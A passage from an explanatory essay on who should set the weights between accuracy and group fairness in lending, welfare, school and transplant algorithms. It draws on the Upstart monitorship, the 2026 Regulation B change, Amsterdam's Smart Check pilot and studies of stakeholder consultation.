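In the terms used earlier for the invented lender, Upstart gives accuracy lexical priority and the monitor sets a minimum accuracy. Neither considers whether a particular gain in fairness justifies the loss of accuracy. The monitor would accept a 9-point loss for a small improvement in approval ratios as readily as for a large one, as long as the improvement was unlikely to be due to chance.

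A lender could instead decide in advance how large a loss of accuracy matters to its business. The monitor knew of institutions that would reject an alternative if a standard accuracy measure fell by more than, say, 5%, and some use the same figure to decide when an ageing model needs rebuilding. Similarly, Upstart typically replaces its own model only if the new one improves the error score by at least one point, because a smaller gain doesn't justify the cost of the change. This suggests that Upstart could ignore a loss of half a point, but not the 4.8 points that Model 2 lost.

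### Why Upstart refused

Upstart told the monitor that, unlike an ordinary bank, it supplies technology, and its business depends on offering the most accurate predictions possible. It said the banks and investors that fund its loans are highly sensitive to the accuracy of predictions about default and early repayment. It also argued that the monitor's method was statistically unsound because, as in the example above, an operator should measure the difference between two models directly, together with the uncertainty in that difference.

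Nat Hoopes, Upstart's head of public policy, gave American Banker another reason. He had seen no sign that the regulators responsible for banks' soundness were comfortable with giving up accuracy in predicting defaults, and he recalled the lenders who cared only about volume before the subprime mortgage crisis. In the Student Borrower Protection Center's *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse* (2024), he says that Upstart's own measures achieve the same fairness objectives as the monitor's recommendations, a claim the monitor did not verify.

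The monitor's figures give the commercial argument some support. If investors expected 3.6% less profit under Model 2, some might have taken their money elsewhere. Stephen Hayes, who led the monitor's legal team, thought lenders were fooling themselves if they believed half a percentage point on a test score would decide whether they made a profit, since a model's accuracy changes anyway when the economy or the applicants change. Upstart could have helped settle this by using Model 2 for a small random share of applicants and comparing the repayments, although the full results would have taken years.

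Upstart did make many other changes. It now tests for disparate impact before every update, checks whether individual variables act as stand-ins for race, sex or age, and looks for alternatives whenever a group's approval ratio falls below 0.90. However, it planned to use its newest search technique only when the ratio fell below 0.80, or when the model both had a serious disparity and overpredicted defaults for the group. Between 0.80 and 0.90 it would normally use an older method, citing the cost of running the new one.

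The gap between the two thresholds could matter a great deal to applicants. If a lender approves 60% of the comparison group, a ratio of 0.90 means approving 54% of the other group, and 0.80 means approving 48%. A lender that approved 50%, a ratio of about 0.83, would look for a fairer model but would not use the new technique, its best tool for finding one. The monitor recommended using the technique for every ratio below 0.90 if it worked as well as Upstart believed.

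Upstart also proposed to get around the dispute by working with the other parties to design a special credit programme. The programme would give disadvantaged applicants lower interest rates based on the neighbourhoods where they lived, and each bank would decide whether to take part. This could have helped some borrowers without affecting the model's accuracy, but it would have left the standard for judging alternative models unchanged. The monitor and both advocacy groups said they were not in a position to collaborate on the programme or endorse it, and they took no view on its merits.

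The monitorship ended in March 2024 with the disagreement unresolved. Upstart had adopted nearly all of the recommendations, but it rejected the one that would have determined whether finding a model like Model 2 changed who got a loan.

### Where American law stands in late 2026

Neither side could point to a court decision that settled the matter. Under the federal rules on credit discrimination, a practice could be illegal if a lender's need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by less harmful means. Some courts have asked for an "equally effective" alternative, and others for one that serves the lender's legitimate interests. The monitor knew of no case that applied these standards to a comparison like the one between Upstart's models. It thought a court would probably accept its approach, but acknowledged that a court might side with Upstart.

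The federal government has since withdrawn the rule behind the argument. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans discrimination in lending, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the regulation that applies it. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule issued in April, states that the Act does not cover disparate impact. It took effect on 21 July. A lender still breaks federal law if it treats people differently because of their race or sex, or deliberately uses a neutral-looking factor as a substitute for either. But the regulation no longer gives lenders a reason to look for a Model 2.

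The CFPB bases its decision mainly on the wording of the Act. In 2015 the Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, partly because that law refers to the effects of actions as well as to motives. The agency finds no similar language in the credit law. It also worries that lenders who fear being sued over unequal results will consider race to avoid those results. Opponents reply that the phrase "on the basis of" can cover effects, that congressional reports from the 1970s endorsed an effects test, and that regulators had accepted one for about fifty years. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the credit law allows disparate impact claims.

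The agency received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposing the rule, and adopted it as proposed. It responded to objections about the likely consequences by saying that "policy cannot override the law." It expects lenders to save money on compliance but, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress, said it lacked the data to estimate how much.

The change does not end disparate impact law for all lenders. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an analysis by the National Consumer Law Center, explains what remains:

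| Type of claim | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mortgages and other home-related loans | Borrowers can still sue under the Fair Housing Act, although the federal housing department proposed in January to repeal its own regulation on disparate impact |
| Personal loans, car loans and credit cards, under federal law | A borrower would have to persuade a court to reject the CFPB's reading of the Act |
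| Any loan, under state law | Depends on the state; New York, New Jersey, Massachusetts, Illinois and California are among those with strong laws |

The Federal Trade Commission, which polices many nonbank lenders, also stopped enforcing disparate impact claims in August (Berry 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). State rules face challenges too. The Mortgage Bankers Association has sued to block New Jersey's new rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

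Opponents of the federal rule have filed at least two lawsuits. Lawyers from Relman Colfax, Upstart's former monitor, represent the National Fair Housing Alliance in one. LDF represents the plaintiffs in the other, which Rouzer (2026) announced on 29 October in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. If either suit succeeds, the old wording could return, but lenders would still have no agreed figure for how much accuracy they must give up.

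The new rule also makes Upstart's proposed compromise harder to carry out. For-profit lenders can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for a special credit programme, and they must provide more evidence to use other protected characteristics.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

The dispute in Amsterdam began over whether the city should use a model at all. Guo, Geiger and Braun (2025) reconstructed the project in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw.

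When someone in Amsterdam applied for welfare, a caseworker checked the application and could send it to investigators, who could demand bank records and sometimes visit the applicant's home unannounced. Many of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted a model called Smart Check to take over the first step, hoping to investigate fewer people and find a larger share of the applications with serious errors.

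Smart Check gave each applicant a risk score based on 15 characteristics, including previous benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. It was an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up a separate contribution from each characteristic, so staff could see what had raised a person's score. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations and left out sex, nationality, age and obvious substitutes such as postcodes.

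These precautions could not remove every source of bias. The training records covered only people someone had already chosen to investigate, so they contained little information about errors by applicants who had never aroused suspicion.

The city also had to choose a fairness metric. It decided that each group's share of wrongful investigations should match its share of applicants. If 400 of 1,000 applicants were foreign nationals and the model wrongly flagged 50 people, about 20 of those 50 should be foreign nationals. This metric focuses on the harm an innocent applicant would care about most. But a model can satisfy it while wrongly flagging many people, as long as it spreads the mistakes in proportion to group size.

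### The Participation Council says no

In the autumn of 2021, city staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of 15 people that included welfare recipients and their advocates. It was a sensible group to ask, because non-claimants had predicted claimants' views badly in the American and British welfare experiments. Members were suspicious from the start. In the previous decade, the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, many of them with an immigrant background.

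In response to the council's criticism, the city reduced the number of characteristics it planned to use in the model and dropped some that might introduce bias, including age. The council's members still objected after two more meetings. In March 2022 they wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should stop it. They also called it disproportionate, because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

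The council rejected the project itself, so no value of *w* could have met its objection. The city could have scored "keep the caseworkers" for accuracy and fairness alongside the models, but neither an accuracy score nor a gap between groups measures the harm the council objected to, which was subjecting every applicant to algorithmic suspicion to catch a few.

The city also had a case, because the caseworkers it would otherwise rely on made mistakes and had biases of their own. When the city tested their past decisions, it found that they had wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often than other applicants. If Smart Check had worked as planned, fewer innocent people would have faced an investigation. Someone who gave that great weight could reasonably have wanted a test before deciding. The city decided to go ahead, and the council withdrew from the project.

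### From the first bias test to the end of the pilot

In the first test, the model wrongly flagged foreign nationals more often than Dutch nationals, and men more often than women. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were nearly twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. Leaving nationality out of the data did not make the results equal, because other characteristics can carry much of the same information.

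The team then reweighted the training data. Past cases in which investigators had found serious errors by people with a non-Western nationality counted for less, and similar cases involving people with a Western nationality counted for more. The model therefore learned a weaker link between characteristics typical of non-Western nationals and high risk. After the change, Dutch and foreign nationals were about equally likely to be wrongly flagged. In internal tests, the model also seemed better than caseworkers at picking out applications that deserved a closer look.

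The city had already decided what counted as fair, and its engineers adjusted the weights on the training cases until the model came close to that standard. These weights are different from the ones a stakeholder would set between fairness and accuracy.

From April to July 2023, the city tried Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications. The improvements did not last. The model flagged more people than the city had hoped and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications with errors. It was also biased again, this time in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. One possible reason is that ordinary applicants differed from the people in the old investigation files. With so few applications, some of the difference may also have been chance.

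Members of the team wanted about another year to improve the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the project in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very hard to defend an algorithm that turned out to be heavily biased. The city put the project's cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for outside consultants.

The Participation Council had argued that the project was disproportionate and violated people's rights. The failed pilot tested whether the model was accurate and treated groups equally, so neither success nor failure would have settled that argument. The results support the general worry that a model might go wrong in ways its designers had not expected. They give less support to the specific fear of another scandal involving immigrants, because the bias in the pilot was in the opposite direction.

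### Who had the final say

Upstart and Amsterdam each kept the final decision but answered to different people. Upstart needed banks and investors to keep funding its loans. Those funders had no part in the monitorship, but their expected reaction was the main reason for Upstart's refusal. Groot Wassink had to defend his decision before an elected city council, which may help explain why he stopped a project his own staff wanted to continue. Welfare applicants can vote, but they are a small part of the electorate, and their advisory council could not stop the project in 2022.

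In both cases, outside critics had the most influence over how the operator built and tested its model. Upstart changed its tests and agreed to search for alternatives more often, and Amsterdam removed characteristics from its model. The critics failed when their demands would have made Upstart give up accuracy or Amsterdam give up the project itself, which the operators considered essential. An operator can therefore truthfully report that it accepted most of the advice, even if it rejected the part that mattered most to its critics.

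Better evidence would have helped more in the Upstart dispute than in the Amsterdam one. Upstart and its monitor both wanted an accurate model and a smaller racial gap, so a trial that showed what Model 2 cost investors might have brought them closer together. They could also have agreed in December 2020 on a maximum loss of accuracy, before either side knew which models that limit would rule out. Amsterdam and the Participation Council had no such shared goals. The city could have asked the council whether to build Smart Check before asking how, but this would have been worthwhile only if the city had been willing to drop the project when the council objected.

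## Can consulting stakeholders still entrench existing priorities?

Amsterdam's welfare advisers persuaded the city to change Smart Check but not to abandon it. An operator can also keep its priorities while accepting every answer, because it usually decides which options people compare, what they can say about them, who takes part and how to combine the answers. The result may be harder to challenge than if the operator had asked nobody, since the operator can say that stakeholders chose it.

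### Ranking schools that are already unequal

Most American school districts assign children to schools by address, so segregated neighbourhoods produce segregated schools. In 2011 San Francisco introduced an algorithm that assigned places using families' rankings of schools, partly to make classrooms more diverse. In *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, Robertson and Salehi (2020) studied the results using the district's policy documents and interviews with parents.

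Families could rank as many of the 72 elementary schools as they liked. The algorithm followed these rankings as far as the available seats allowed. Some children had priority for popular schools, and a lottery settled ties. By 2018 the system had made segregation worse, and the school board voted to replace it.

The main problem was how families ranked the schools. Even if every child had got their first choice, the schools would have remained heavily segregated by race and income. A parent without a car could not easily choose a distant school that had no bus route. White, well-off parents said that their friends strongly preferred a few schools seen as the best, which often had more white, well-off pupils. The district gave priority to children from neighbourhoods with the lowest-performing schools. Most of these children got their first choice, but many still went to under-served schools.

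An advisory council of African American parents wanted the district to create good programmes in poorer neighbourhoods, so that children would not have to leave their neighbourhoods to attend one. Parents could not express that request by ranking the existing schools.

The hypothetical lender could use the same limitation to justify keeping its current model, A. Applicants with a *w* of 0.5 prefer model B, then A, then C. If the lender shows them only A and C, they will choose A. The lender can then truthfully report that applicants compared two models and preferred its current one.

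Missing data can also limit which priorities stakeholders are asked to weigh, as it did in the donor-lung exercise of the American transplant network, OPTN. According to the network's minutes (OPTN, 2020), there was a lot of interest in patients' quality of life and in survival beyond one year, but the exercise included neither. One person at the meeting said the network's data made quality of life hard to predict.

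Operators don't have to fix the options in advance. Robertson and Salehi suggest letting families weigh features such as distance and language programmes, comment on which children should get priority, and discuss the design together. They also accept that collecting preferences can build trust where people have fairly equal power and resources. San Francisco's experience is therefore a good argument against making rankings the only form of input, but a weaker one against asking families at all, since assigning children by address reproduces neighbourhood segregation in schools.

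### Preferences the form has no room for

A San Francisco parent might want a good school for her own child and also want the city's schools to be less segregated. When she ranks schools, she can express only the first wish. *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation* (Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe, 2024) proposes asking people about both.

They study a designer who divides goods among people. Normally the designer asks how much each person values each good, then maximises the total value. Shirali and colleagues add people's feelings about inequality, using a standard model from behavioural economics:

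value to a person = value of their own goods − α × how far others are ahead − β × how far others are behind

Both distances are averages over everyone else. Anyone who is not ahead of the person counts as zero in the distance behind, and anyone who is not behind counts as zero in the distance ahead. The number α measures how much the person dislikes being worse off than others, and β measures how much they dislike being better off. Shirali and colleagues assume that α is at least as large as β and that both are below one half.

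Suppose Ana and Ben are to share two food parcels:

| | Value of parcel X | Value of parcel Y |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 10 |
| Ben | 6 | 9 |

Ana values each parcel more than Ben does, so the usual method gives her both, for a total of 19. Now suppose that each has an α of 0.2 and a β of 0.1. Ana's value falls to 17.1 (19 − 0.1 × 19) because she dislikes being ahead. Ben's falls to −3.8 (0 − 0.2 × 19) because he dislikes being behind, and the total is 13.3. If Ben gets parcel Y instead, each has goods worth 9, nobody is ahead, and the total is 18.

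The change lowers the score from 19 to 18 on the original measure but raises it by 4.7 on the measure that includes their views on inequality. It also leaves Ana with less than half of what she had.

Shirali and colleagues prove that in their model, the loss by the original measure grows at most in proportion to people's dislike of inequality and does not grow with the number of people. This is reassuring, because under some strict fairness rules the loss can approach the entire value as more people take part. The gain can be many times larger than the loss when people value the goods almost equally. But someone who would have received nearly everything in a group of *n* people can end up with about one *n*th of it.

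The gain is less informative than the loss. The designer chooses the division that scores best on the new measure, so the old division can never beat it on that measure, whatever people's preferences are. The loss shows that the designer can include those preferences without giving up much. The result is purely theoretical, and it assumes that people report α and β honestly, though Ben would have an obvious reason to exaggerate his.

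The designer also keeps some control by choosing which objectives people can express and by adding up everyone's values with equal weight. A person who thinks past discrimination should count can't say so unless it is on the list. Similarly, a simpler question in the food-aid survey hid many respondents' wish for a balance. But even a short list that includes inequality lets people object to something they previously had to accept.

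### Who takes part

Stanford's *Whose?*, a chapter of a textbook on machine learning from human preferences, explains how unequal participation can set the weights without anyone intending it. Its example is an AI assistant that helps researchers review conference papers and learns from past reviews what a good one looks like. If every review counts equally, people who write more reviews have more influence. They tend to be senior researchers, people at prestigious institutions and native English speakers. The assistant then nudges everyone else towards their style.

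If 30 senior reviewers write ten reviews each and 70 junior reviewers write two each, the seniors supply 300 of the 440 reviews, so 30% of the reviewers have 68% of the influence. The designers could instead give every reviewer the same total weight. This would make the estimate noisier, because a person who has written two reviews would count as much as one who has written ten.

Stanford also describes a feedback loop in which junior reviewers find the assistant unhelpful, stop using it and so supply even less data. Its simplest model takes the ratio of the quality of help seniors get to the quality juniors get, and raises it to the power 1.2 in each round. A 10% advantage for seniors grows to 27% after five rounds and 80% after ten. This assumes that each addition of data helps more than the last. If the power were 0.8, the advantage would shrink to 3% after five rounds. Extra data usually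 brings diminishing returns, so the gap may well close by itself, unless the people who are poorly served stop using the assistant altogether.

The transplant network has real figures on who takes part. In early 2022 it invited anyone to help set the weights for allocating donor kidneys by comparing pairs of patient descriptions. Larkin (2022), in *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise*, reports that 431 people did so:

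| Group | Share of participants | Share of the vote if groups count equally |
|---|---|---|
| Transplant hospital professionals | 65% | 17% |
| Other transplant, medical or research professionals | 11% | 17% |
| Patients | 10% | 17% |
| Professionals who recover donated organs | 8% | 17% |
| Tissue-matching laboratory professionals | 6% | 17% |
| General public and others | 1% | 17% |

A parallel exercise for the pancreas drew a similar crowd. OPTN (2022) counted 390 participants, 63% of them hospital professionals and 12% patients.

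Larkin warns that the overall kidney ratings lean towards the views of hospital professionals, and gives a second version in which the six groups count equally. This raises the patients' share from 10% to 17%, but professionals still have two-thirds of the weight because they make up four of the six groups. If the network had used just two groups, professionals and everyone else, each would have had half. Most participants in the patient group were transplant recipients or their relatives, so people still waiting for a kidney had a smaller part in the exercise than the 10% suggests.

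The imbalance may not have changed the broad result. On average, the six groups ranked medical urgency first and being near the donor last. Professionals also know things that patients may not, such as how long a kidney can safely travel. But Larkin found that the weights varied between groups, and the welfare experiments showed that outsiders can badly misjudge what the people affected want. Publishing each group's weights separately, as Larkin does, at least lets readers see who would gain from each way of combining them.

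### Committee weights and community weights

The lung exercise came close to comparing weights set with and without broad input. In October 2020 the network's lung committee had three different sets of weights: those implied by the existing rules, those from its own members' answers and those from the wider transplant community. Minutes from later that month (OPTN, 2020) note in particular that distance counted for much more in the existing rules than in the answers people gave. Having seen the community's results, the committee then prepared to repeat its own exercise.

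This is evidence that asking people can expose a priority they don't share. The wider community's influence is harder to judge, because the committee's own first answers might have led to a similar change. Its members gave their new answers after seeing the community's results, so the two sets of answers were not independent. The network could learn more by having a committee draft a complete policy before it sees any outside answers, then comparing that draft with the final version.

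The comparison at the food charity in Pittsburgh is looser because it was between stakeholders' combined weights and dispatchers' past choices, which reflected haste and convenience as well as values. The stakeholders' weights spread donations more evenly, but dispatchers with time to think might have chosen the same weights.

### Influence written into the formula

Even if the right people take part and can say what they want, the rule for combining their answers may give some of them extra influence. Waggoner (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Adaptive Utility-Weighted Benchmarking*, proposes a way to include stakeholders' priorities in the tests that researchers use to compare AI systems. Each group *h* has a weight *w*<sub>hk</sub> on each measure *k*, and the combined weight on that measure is

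combined weight = (sum over groups of *a*<sub>h</sub> × *w*<sub>hk</sub>) / (sum over groups of *a*<sub>h</sub>)

where *a*<sub>h</sub> is the importance of the group. Waggoner says this could reflect population size or "institutional priority". The choice can reverse the outcome. Suppose the lender's managers put 0.9 of their weight on accuracy and 0.1 on the approval gap, while its applicants put 0.4 on accuracy and 0.6 on the gap:

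| Basis for group importance | Managers : applicants | Combined *w* | Model chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 10 : 1,000 | 1.47 | C |
| Equal groups | 1 : 1 | 0.54 | B |
| Institutional priority | 4 : 1 | 0.25 | A |

Waggoner's defence is that no group can dominate unless its importance number openly gives it more authority. This is an advantage over a rule with hidden weights, because applicants who see an importance number of 4 can demand to know why it isn't 1.

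The defence does not extend to a second formula in the same framework, which drops the importance numbers and multiplies each group's weight by its influence in a network:

combined weight = sum over groups of *w*<sub>hk</sub> × *C*(*h*, *k*)

*C*(*h*, *k*) is the sum of all the routes that connect group *h* to measure *k*, with longer routes usually counting for less. Suppose a direct link counts as 0.5 and a route with one stop counts as 0.125. Managers and applicants each have a direct link to both measures. If those are the only links, *w* is 0.54 and B wins, as with equal groups. Suppose the managers are also connected to four parts of the model that affect its accuracy, such as its training data. These four routes double their influence over the weight on accuracy, from 0.5 to 1. The combined weights become 1.1 on accuracy and 0.35 on the gap, so *w* falls to 0.32 and A wins. Counting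 longer routes would lower *w* further.

In this example, managers get more say because they already run the system, not because anyone decided they deserve it. Applicants would have to examine the whole network to find this out. Waggoner replies that designers can strengthen the links of under-represented groups, and that ordinary tests are even more centralised because their developers set all the weights. Both points are fair, but the first depends on the designers wanting to make the correction. The framework is theoretical, and Waggoner presents no results from using it.

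Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025), in *The Last Vote*, propose a formula for rating the severity of harms that AI causes to democracy. Seven groups take part, including technical experts, industry and affected communities. Each group gets a score:

*u* = α × fit with the evidence + β × expertise + γ × impact on the group

The group's share of influence is *e*<sup>*u*</sup> divided by the sum of *e*<sup>*u*</sup> over all seven groups. Sahoo and Chhawacharia set α at 1, β between 0.5 and 1.5, and γ between 0.8 and 2, and they give affected communities the highest γ.

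They don't say how to score expertise or impact, though these scores strongly affect how much influence each group has. Suppose both run from 0 to 1 and every group fits the evidence equally well. An affected community with expertise of 0.2 and impact of 1 scores 0.5 × 0.2 + 2 × 1 = 2.1. Technical experts with expertise of 1 and impact of 0.2 score 1.5 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 1.66. The community has about 1.6 times the experts' influence. If an assessor rates the impact on the community at 0.5 instead of 1, the community's score falls to 1.1 and it has a little over half the experts' influence. Because the formula is exponential, the choice of scale matters too. Scoring the original example from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1 would give the community about 81 times the experts' influence.

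An expertise term makes sense for questions that have better and worse answers, such as whether a model will predict defaults accurately. It makes much less sense for deciding how many extra wrong predictions to accept for a smaller gap, unless expertise includes knowing what it is like to be refused. Sahoo and Chhawacharia do describe affected communities' experience as knowledge that audits can't replace. They also say that when groups cannot agree, the most protective assessment by the affected communities should prevail, a rule that could matter more than the formula. They acknowledge that their method of combining weights may overlook power and strategic manipulation.

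### Learning to expect less

People consulted through a fair procedure can answer honestly and still ask for little because they have learned to expect little. The philosopher Jon Elster called such preferences adaptive and illustrated them with the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Amartya Sen argued that long deprivation can have this effect on whole groups. He cited a 1944 health survey near Calcutta, just after the Bengal famine, in which widowers complained of poor health far more often than widows, who were probably worse off. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum described a woman at an Indian brick kiln who did not protest earning less than the men because she saw no prospect of changing it.

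An applicant whose neighbours have always had trouble getting loans might similarly see a 12-point gap as progress. She might report a *w* of 0.3, which selects A, even though she would have said 0.6 if she had thought the lender would seriously consider B. Asking her what gap she could tolerate is especially risky, because her answer is likely to depend on the gaps she is used to.

The evidence doesn't suggest that people affected by algorithms generally ask for less. Welfare claimants were warier of AI than other people were, and Amsterdam's advisers asked the city to scrap its model. This doesn't rule out adaptation, because the claimants might have asked for even more if officials had treated them better. Researchers could test for it by telling a random half of loan applicants what fairer lenders have achieved, then comparing the two halves' answers.

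Suspecting adaptation is not a good enough reason to change someone's answer. If an analyst raises the applicant's *w* from 0.3 to 0.6, the lender uses the analyst's guess instead of her judgment, and another analyst could lower it with equal confidence. Elster distinguished between unconsciously adjusting to one's circumstances and deliberately deciding to want less, but the two are hard to tell apart from questionnaire answers. The applicant may also have good reasons for a low weight, such as fearing that a less accurate model will approve her for a loan she can't repay.

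Stanford's chapter suggests respecting stated preferences by default and overriding them only when they harm other people, when people formed them under poor conditions such as exhaustion, or when individually reasonable choices add up to a bad result for everyone. It also warns that if the assistant in its example corrects every reviewer towards a community standard that comes from the dominant group, junior reviewers may have their own voice "corrected away."

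Nussbaum's solution was to guarantee everyone certain basic entitlements, whether or not they ask for them, and let people decide how to use them. A cap on the lender's approval gap would likewise protect applicants whether or not they asked for it. The lender could also show applicants the full range of available models and ask for their preferences again, which would respect their judgment while giving them a reason to expect more.

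### Consultation as cover

Sometimes an operator collects people's answers and then does what it had already planned. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, call this "participation-washing". They compare three ways people take part in building AI. Many do so without pay or even without knowing it, for example when they label images to prove they are human. Others attend short consultations. A few have a lasting partnership with the designers, which Sloane and colleagues call "participation as justice". They warn that once cities require workshops before approving projects, the workshops can become performances in which experts ignore what people say.

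A consultation can also be useful without giving participants any power. American companies widely adopted participatory design for office technology in the 1970s and 1980s. *Power to the People?* (2022) observes that this improved products but was very unlikely to empower the people who helped. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) connects the categories used by Sloane and colleagues to Arnstein's older "Ladder of Citizen Participation", which ranks participation by how much power citizens gain.

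In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) looked for this pattern in 22 documents about public-sector technology in three American places. In Allegheny County, officials responsible for the child-welfare screening tool wrote that community engagement had been a priority and counted six meetings about the project. The stakeholders they named were mostly professionals, such as caseworkers, service providers and a family court judge. None of the documents shows the families scored by the tool taking part.

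The Detroit police signed a contract for facial recognition in 2017 without public input or council approval. Residents objected at council hearings in 2020, but the council renewed the contract. A law passed the next year requires a public hearing and a council vote before the police deploy new surveillance technology. But it lets the police go ahead without the council in an emergency, and lets them define what counts as one.

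Oakland gave the public more power. Its council can approve surveillance technology only after considering the advice of a privacy commission and finding that the benefits outweigh the costs. But the nine volunteer commissioners had no full-time staff, and a lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney's office of failing to provide documents the commission had requested.

Pandey and Saxena argue that record-keeping filters out the strongest criticism. An agency can easily report how many meetings it held, but its forms have no place for the view that the system should not exist. The Allegheny records fit this argument well. However, official documents contain only what agencies wrote down, which may not be everything that influenced them. Pandey and Saxena also interpret Oakland's partial success as shifting the problem to whether officials obey the law, so it is hard to see what evidence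 would count against their theory.

A consultation may also be genuine even if the objectors lose. A Detroit councillor defended his vote by saying that victims of crime wanted every available tool. He may have listened to the objectors and disagreed. An operator can make its good faith easier to check by saying beforehand how it will use the answers. If the lender promises to adopt whichever of its three models a panel of applicants chooses, it can't use the panel to justify a choice it has already made. Applicants can't tell whether the lender has kept a promise only to take their views into account.

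### When affected people are the incumbents

People who depend on a system can also defend its existing priorities. Robertson and Salehi report that when San Francisco tried to widen access to education, advantaged families, who were as affected by the algorithm as anyone else, resisted because they were determined to get their children into a heavily oversubscribed school.

The kidney exercise shows that such claims can be reasonable. The existing rules gave priority to patients who had donated a kidney. When participants had to choose between a past donor and someone who had waited 10 to 15 years, one donor wrote that lowering the priority would be "acting in bad faith to all of us who were living donors". Others said that the priority encouraged people to donate. But another participant thought it unfair that past donors already came first for most of the kidneys they were offered. The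 donors had an advantage to protect, but they had also been told before donating that they would have that advantage.

A well-organised minority can also take over an open consultation. The economist Mancur Olson argued in the 1960s that small groups whose members each have a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little. Suppose the lender invites comments from 1,000 applicants with a *w* of 0.5 and from 50 members of an investors' club with a *w* of 0.1. If 3% of the applicants and 80% of the club reply, the lender receives 30 answers from applicants and 40 from the club. The median is 0.1, so A wins, even though 95% of those invited would have preferred B. A random sample of 70 would have included only about three club members, but it can leave out the people with the most at stake, who would have responded to an open invitation.

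More consultation is not always the best protection for people with less power. In 2014 San Francisco considered giving children who lived near a school priority over children from under-served neighbourhoods. Matt Kasman, a doctoral student, showed officials simulations in which changing the order of priority made access to education less equal, and they rejected the proposal. A vote dominated by families who lived near the popular schools could easily have approved it.

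## Who has the best claim to set the weights?

Upstart and Amsterdam made the final decisions about their models because nobody else had the power to overrule them, but that doesn't mean they should have. Besides the operator, the candidates to set the weights are legislators and regulators, the people affected, the general public, and courts enforcing rights that no weighting may override.

An invented hospital makes it easier to compare their claims. Its emergency department sees 50,000 patients a year, and an algorithm flags those who may need a doctor at once. One patient in ten needs an interpreter. The hospital has thinner records on these patients, so the algorithm misses more of their emergencies. The hospital can flag them at a lower risk score, which catches more emergencies but also causes more false alarms. If a tenth of each group has a real emergency, three settings might look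 like this:

| Setting | Accuracy | Emergencies missed, patients who need an interpreter | Emergencies missed, other patients | Gap (points) | All missed emergencies a year | False alarms a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 90% | 12% | 4% | 8 | 240 | 4,760 |
| Middle | 89% | 8% | 4% | 4 | 220 | 5,280 |
| Strict | 87% | 5% | 4% | 1 | 205 | 6,295 |

Moving from the current setting to the middle one catches 20 more emergencies and adds 520 false alarms, or 26 for each extra emergency caught. Moving from the middle setting to the strict one catches another 15 and adds 1,015 false alarms, or about 68 for each. If *w* is again the accuracy a person would give up to narrow the gap by one point, the current setting is best when *w* is below 0.25, the middle one when it is between 0.25 and 0.67, and the strict one when it is above 0.67.

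Every false alarm takes up a doctor's time, so other patients wait longer, clinicians have more work, and taxpayers may have to fund more staff. Future patients also have a stake, because today's records will train the next model.

### The operator

The hospital knows things that outsiders don't, such as how many extra false alarms the night shift can handle. It also paid for the system, and it has a reason to avoid mistakes because it is the one that patients sue when the system misses an emergency.

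But liability gives the hospital a financial reason to put less weight on missed emergencies among patients who find it harder to sue. Suppose each false alarm costs €200 in staff time. The middle setting then costs €104,000 more a year than the current one, or €5,200 for each extra emergency caught. If one missed emergency in 20 leads to a payout of €100,000, a miss costs the hospital €5,000 on average, so the current setting is slightly cheaper. If patients who need an interpreter have less access to lawyers, and only one in 50 of their missed emergencies leads to a payout, the average cost of missing one falls to €2,000.

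Ownership is also a weak argument here. It carries more weight when people can easily go elsewhere, which someone in an ambulance can't.

Clinicians' knowledge is a good reason to let them estimate what each setting would do and reject any that is unsafe, but it doesn't determine how many false alarms are worth accepting to catch one more emergency. Wong argues in *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness* that any fairness metric favours some stakeholders over others, so choosing one is a political question that better engineering can't settle. In the hospital, clinicians may care most about how many flagged patients are real emergencies, while a patient cares about the chance of being missed.

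### Legislators and regulators

Elected legislators have the authority to make rules for people who disagree with those rules, and voters can remove legislators from office. Legislators can also give a regulator the power to set one standard for every hospital.

Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, work out what such a regulator would do. They imagine a social planner who has a limited number of places to give out and wants to maximise

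social welfare = sum, over everyone who gets a place, of (weight on the person's group × expected outcome)

The best rule ranks people by the product in brackets and gives out places from the top until none are left. In the hospital, suppose that everyone with a real emergency gains equally from seeing a doctor at once, and the planner counts that gain 1.5 times as much for patients who need an interpreter. A patient who needs an interpreter and has a 10% risk then ranks level with a patient who doesn't need one and has a 15% risk.

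The weights change the cut-offs but not the risk estimates. However much the planner cares about equality, she wants the most accurate estimates the data allow, and she lets the model use every characteristic, including group membership. Clinicians and engineers could therefore build the model while somebody else sets the weights. These two tasks are harder to separate where the law forbids different cut-offs for different groups.

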